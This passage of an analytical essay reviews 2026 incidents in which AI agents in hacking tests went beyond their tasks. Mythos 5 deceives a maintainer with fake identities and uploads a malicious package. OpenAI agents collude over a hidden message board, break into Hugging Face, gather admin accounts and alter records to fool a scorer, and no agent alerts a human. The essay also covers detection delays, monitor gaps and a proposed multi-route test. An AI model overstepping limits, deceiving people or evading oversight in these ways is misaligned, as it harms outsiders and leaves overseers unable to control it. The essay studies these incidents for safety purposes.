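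The model turned to deception because its code had to go through a person to get into the project. AISI had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor told it to leave people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

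According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. A model may therefore gain access that its own developer never gave it by using what another developer's model left behind.

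It matters whether Mythos 5 believed that its targets were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, simulated the situation and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people were part of the test, but for unsound reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent problems.

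Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right for the original incident, where the maintainer was a real person, but is harder to apply to the replays, where a model that calls the people simulated is correct. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising that they were being tested.

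### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

Earlier in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

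OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The specified flaw is not enough to break into an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

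Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed that a second check would read the records of their work and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

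Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. But 66 also showed a broader interest in passwords, access keys or computers that the group could share. This is a small example of what Carlsmith's argument about options predicts, since such access is useful for many purposes. The agents kept collecting it, and on 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

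These counts of motives are rough. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not check its classifications in detail, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

At one point the agents could have approached a person instead of hacking. One of them had found the login details for an email account and considered using the hijacked account to politely ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents on the message board for consent. One vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and worked out the first successful attack, so it was apparently willing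 to break into a company's servers even though it objected to the email.

An AI that cared only about its chance of success would have had little reason to rule out the email, so the veto looks more like a rule learned in training than a calculation. Two weeks later, Mythos 5 did far worse things to real people in AISI's test. The difference suggests that a model's route may depend partly on which misconduct its developer has trained it to avoid. However, the veto was a single decision, and the two models had different tasks.

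Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest.

In Christiano's scenario, if one AI misbehaves alone, other AIs stop it or alert people. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six of the Hugging Face agents that had even considered alerting a human, and none that tried. That is a bad sign for anyone who counts on other AIs to intervene, but these agents were unusually likely to cooperate with each other, because about 95 per cent were copies of one research model, many had the same problem, and OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents.

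### Real targets in supposedly offline tests

Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register there, and the first one it tried to get required a phone number. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, but it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

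Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

The other three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
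- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. In most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned tasks in these incidents, and no attempts to coordinate or evade oversight. An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in a test run by the security company Irregular, when it broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of the test's fictional target.

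In October, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip to police in Philadelphia. A false tip needs only a web form, but it could lead officers to search a building or question somebody. It is one of the few actions in these incidents that could obviously have had physical effects, in this case by prompting people to act.

### Who noticed, and how soon

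| Incident | Aim | Route | Who noticed | How long it took | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test, July 2026 | Solve a hacking challenge | Cyber and social | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to three days | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Learn how a test was scored | Cyber, after a veto on emailing someone | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began | Many runs ended suddenly, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
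| Three Anthropic incidents, disclosed in July 2026 | Solve hacking challenges | Cyber, with one attempt to pay for a phone number | Anthropic, searching old records | After the runs had ended | One model stopped itself |
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Solve a hacking challenge | Cyber | Anthropic, in a later search | About seven months | No intervention by Anthropic, which learned of it too late |

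OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were getting out of their test environments. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided that the test could continue. The agents then caused so much traffic that the shared store crashed. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and fixed some of its weaknesses. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

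The alarms had gone off, but the people in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Meanwhile, once the agents could run their own commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July and was about a separate break-in, into its own research systems. Staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, partly because the two companies had found the same stolen credentials.

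Other delays happened because nobody was watching the tests closely. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Searching old records is a poor substitute for monitoring. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident. After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

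Developers have responded with faster monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects an attempt to break out of a test, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's trials, such monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the company's incidents. A slower monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious Python package because it judged from Mythos 5's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

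The models in these incidents did little to hide from people. The Hugging Face agents worked hard to alter records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed to think about human investigators. If people took days or months to notice these models, an AI that was trying to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed for longer. In mid-2026, such an AI's risk of being caught in any given month may have been lower than developers would have hoped, though it has probably risen since.

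### Why these cases do not reveal a favourite route

None of these tests gave the models robots or connected them to an industrial plant, so even a model that preferred to use them could not have done so. These incidents therefore don't show which route a model would choose if it had all three.

The prominence of hacking is also weak evidence about which route a misaligned AI would take. Almost every model had been told to act as a hacker and given the tools to do it, usually with its safeguards switched off. A model looking for a hidden file on a network will naturally try a stolen password before it tries hiring someone.

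The social evidence is a little stronger, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to invent people. It shows that a model may deceive strangers when a person is in its way. But Mythos 5 used the fake identities to get the code accepted, so it was combining people and computers rather than choosing people over computers.

The models' aims also limited what they could gain from other routes. The Hugging Face agents had a few days at most to pass a test, so a factory or an alliance with a government would have been useless to them. An AI with the same abilities but longer-term aims might use a different route.

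The known incidents are probably not a representative sample. METR has documented dozens more at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and noisier incidents are more likely to come to light. Suppose models had caused 50 noisy incidents and 50 quiet ones, and investigators found 80 per cent of the noisy ones but only 10 per cent of the quiet ones. They would know of 40 noisy incidents and five quiet ones, and might conclude that misbehaving models are nearly always noisy. Ordinary-looking payments to people would be especially easy to miss in a search for hacking.

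The incidents are much better evidence that models will harm outsiders to achieve a trivial goal. Anthropic built a version of the faulty test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If a model with the same tendencies were running a warehouse or a power station, it could use the equipment there when a task became difficult.

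### Testing a choice of routes

No investigation into these incidents gave a model a choice between hacking a control system, hiring staff and commanding robots. Earlier tests have mostly examined one route at a time, such as breaking into a network, running a shop or steering a robot.

Anthropic came somewhat closer with its experiments on "agentic misalignment", in which models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In the murder scenario, from 2025, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen. The model could use a computer to cause physical harm by cancelling the emergency alert, and most of the models tested did so in at least some runs. But Anthropic had deliberately left the models few alternatives to failure or harm, so the experiment shows what they would do with the means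 available. Anthropic's later case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a human, but these were also separate situations rather than a single choice among several routes.

A better test would give a model one goal and several ways to reach it. In a simulated warehouse, the model might be able to break into the door controls, pay a night worker or redirect a robot, all against its instructions. Researchers could give one route a 60 per cent chance of success and the others 30 per cent, tell the model these odds, and then change which route was most likely to work. If the model always switched to the best route, it would be choosing by the chance of success, but if it kept hacking at 30 per cent, it would be showing a habit or an aversion to the alternatives. Researchers could also vary how long the goal lasted and how likely each route was to be noticed,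 to see whether the model became more patient or more secretive.

Even in a careful version, the warehouse would be simulated and a capable model might realise it, a problem Järviniemi and colleagues also faced. Researchers could use real robots and paid volunteers in a closed building, but they would have to make every harmful action safe without the model finding out.
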